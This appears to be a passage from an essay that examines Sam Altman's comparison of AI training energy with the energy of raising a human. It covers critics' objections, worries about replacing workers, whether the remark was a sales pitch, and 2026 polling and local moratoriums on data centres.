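Part of an upbringing is meant to prepare a person for work. Taxpayers fund medical schools because they want doctors, so the energy that heats the lecture halls is an input to medical care, even though each student is still an end in themselves. The objection therefore applies to food and family life but not to professional schooling. Asking which energy is additional leads to nearly the same division, for a reason unrelated to dignity.

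The most generous defence is that Altman never meant the upbringing to count. He may have been showing critics that if they include a model's training, they must also include twenty years of a person's meals and the entire evolution of the species, which is absurd, so they should leave out preparation altogether. On this reading, he was mocking the idea that childhood is an input to production. This fits his joke about predators and the laughter in the room, and it would explain why he immediately moved on to a test that leaves out both kinds of preparation.

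Altman didn't make this argument, and it would fail even if he had. It is absurd to count the energy of raising a child as part of the energy behind that person's later answers, because people don't raise children in order to get answers from them. A company does train a model to get answers from it, so counting the training energy toward those answers is not absurd.

Landymore's *Sam Altman Fumes That It Takes Longer to Train a Human* also asks what the energy used by AI is for. Landymore writes that the energy used to raise people at least keeps someone fed or warm, whereas AI produces unreliable answers, fake images and chatbot companions that encourage suicidal users. This list is one-sided, because people also use chatbots to understand a diagnosis or repair a program, and that electricity benefits them just as the electricity that heats their homes does. But Landymore's question is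 better than Altman's. If the point of using energy is to benefit people, ChatGPT should be compared with search engines, textbooks and other tools people might use instead, rather than with the people it is supposed to benefit.

### What the word "train" adds

Wong says that you don't "train a human". That is too strong, since hospitals train nurses and airlines train pilots, but those courses have a purpose and an end date. No one would normally use the word for twenty years of living and eating. A reader commenting on Brake's newsletter complains that the word makes humans sound like "an earlier, less efficient version of the same product".

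Altman's arguments can be restated without the word "train." The upbringing argument would then begin with the fact that parents have to feed a person for about twenty years before she can answer hard questions. It doesn't follow from this that anyone who counts the energy used to train a model should also count the energy in her food. To reach that conclusion, Altman would have to show that food is related to her answers in the way that training is related to a model's answers. Using "train" for both lets a listener assume this missing premise.

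The answer-only argument loses nothing, because it doesn't depend on what we call the adult's earlier life.

The analogy is harmless in some other settings. Cotra's forecast used a childhood only as a measure of computation, so the purpose of a childhood didn't matter. The transport planner does not concede that a cyclist's life can be measured in energy, so the commenter on Brake's newsletter goes too far in claiming that anyone comfortable with the comparison has already conceded this about human life.

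Wong also dislikes the word because living a life, in Wong's view, involves struggling, risking failure and sometimes wandering about looking for beauty, while generative AI is meant to make every pursuit as quick and effortless as possible. This is unfair to someone who uses ChatGPT to get through a tax form and then goes for a walk, but it is a good point about activities in which the effort matters more than the result. A student who has a chatbot write her essay may use less energy than she would by writing it, but she doesn't learn to think about the subject, which is why her teacher set the essay.

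### Whether the remark supports replacing people

The Irish Times columnist fears that people will lose their claim on resources. In this reasoning, if AI uses resources more efficiently than people, who need food, housing, education and a liveable income, then giving AI priority seems to make economic sense. The columnist traces this attitude to transhumanism, a movement that hopes to improve or surpass human beings through technology, and quotes the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's description of the brain as a "meat machine". A Tom's Hardware reader joked that the next logical step would be to slaughter all the humans.

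The conclusion needs a premise that Altman didn't state, that people deserve resources only in proportion to what they produce. That premise would give us a reason to neglect babies, pensioners and the severely ill even if ChatGPT didn't exist. Someone who rejects it can accept every figure about energy per answer and still think that people should come first. The columnist rejects it, and says that calling a human being obsolete is a category error because it treats a person as a kind of machine.

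Replacing people usually means replacing them at work, and energy has little to do with that. A human body running at 100 watts uses 0.8 kWh in an eight-hour day, which would cost about five cents as electricity at $0.06 per kWh. An employer who replaces an accountant with a model does it to save her salary or because the model works faster, and would have the same motive if the model used fifty times as much energy. The column's complaint that investors find it extremely desirable to automate work may be right, but Altman's remark adds almost nothing to their reasons.

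Altman's later comments suggest that he doesn't look forward to mass replacement. In May 2026 he told a conference in Sydney that AI had not eliminated white-collar jobs as fast as he had once feared (Small, 2026, *Sam Altman Warned AI Could Lead to a ‘Jobs Apocalypse’*). He said he was "delighted to be wrong" and admitted that he had underestimated the "human part" of employment. This is weak evidence about what he wants, because the head of an AI company has obvious reasons to sound relieved in public. It is better evidence that he had expected many more people to lose their jobs by then.

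### Whether the remark was a sales pitch

Wong and the Irish Times columnist both point out that OpenAI needs enormous amounts of money. At the time, it was reportedly raising funds at a valuation of more than $800 billion. Investors may pay more for something that sounds like a replacement for human minds than for clever software. Blair reports a similar complaint, that people making fortunes from AI have a conflict of interest when they judge human productivity.

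The two writers differ on whether this explains what Altman said. Wong leaves open whether AI companies really believe their products are comparable to people or just think the comparison is good marketing. Wong finds both possibilities alarming, because companies that believe they are building a higher power might treat people and the planet as collateral damage, and using the comparison only as marketing would be deeply misanthropic. The columnist considers the financial motive and concludes that Altman probably means what he says. OpenAI did not reply when Wong asked about the remark.

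A financial motive wouldn't make the claim false. Google has published a measured energy figure for its own chatbot, so anyone can check, without trusting Altman, roughly how long a person can think before using more energy than a model. His motives matter more for figures that only OpenAI can verify, such as his average for ChatGPT, just as his investments matter when he vouches for a power company. The remark would also have been a weak pitch, because an investor hoping for a machine that can replace human labour would want to hear more than that it has "probably" caught up with people in energy efficiency.

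### Altman's later comments and public opinion

Altman doesn't seem to have withdrawn, revised or defended the remark since. When he discussed ChatGPT's water use again in September, he compared it with an almond instead of a person.

Altman has discussed the wider backlash several times. In an August podcast, he said that the industry had not done a good job of explaining AI's benefits, and that some scepticism about rapid change is probably a good feature of human society (Washington Examiner, 2026, *Sam Altman says AI industry has ‘not done a very good job’*). That month he also told Time magazine, "Clearly, people hate data centers", at least for now (Osmonbekov, 2026, *‘Clearly, people hate data centers’*). In September he included OpenAI in the criticism, telling Bloomberg Television that "we have done a bad job ourselves" (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman says AI developers have fumbled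 at communicating the technology's benefits*). He does not cite his New Delhi answer as an example of poor communication in any of these reports.

He was right about the public mood, at least in the United States. Osmonbekov collects three polls from 2026:

| Pollster | Finding |
|---|---|
| Gallup, May | 7 in 10 Americans oppose building data centres in their area, and 48% strongly oppose it |
| Pew Research Center | Americans are much more likely to call data centres bad than good for home energy costs, the environment and nearby quality of life |
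| Fox News | Most registered voters oppose data centres, including 60% of Republicans |

In the Pew survey, 67% of those who had heard a lot about data centres thought the centres were mostly bad for household energy costs. Residents also worry about water, noise and the strain on local services.

These findings concern data centres, and Osmonbekov mentions no poll question about Altman's comparison, so they can't show whether it changed anyone's mind. People had many other reasons to object, including their electricity bills. Only 8% of the Americans who oppose data centres live near one, so most opponents formed their opinion from what they read or heard. The widely shared clip of Altman's comparison could have influenced them, but nobody seems to have measured its effect.

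The opposition has had practical effects. By July, local officials in 38 states had proposed more than 120 moratoriums on data centres. In August, Pennsylvania's governor removed AI data centres from a programme that speeds up permits, and the governor of Texas told regulators to examine data centres more closely before connecting them to the grid. Osmonbekov counts at least 48 projects, worth $156 billion, that local resistance has blocked or stalled. Constantin reports that 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, were blocked or delayed in a single quarter, but that a shortage of grid capacity is the bigger obstacle in Europe. Queued projects in Denmark would need about 60 GW, while the country's peak demand is 7 GW.
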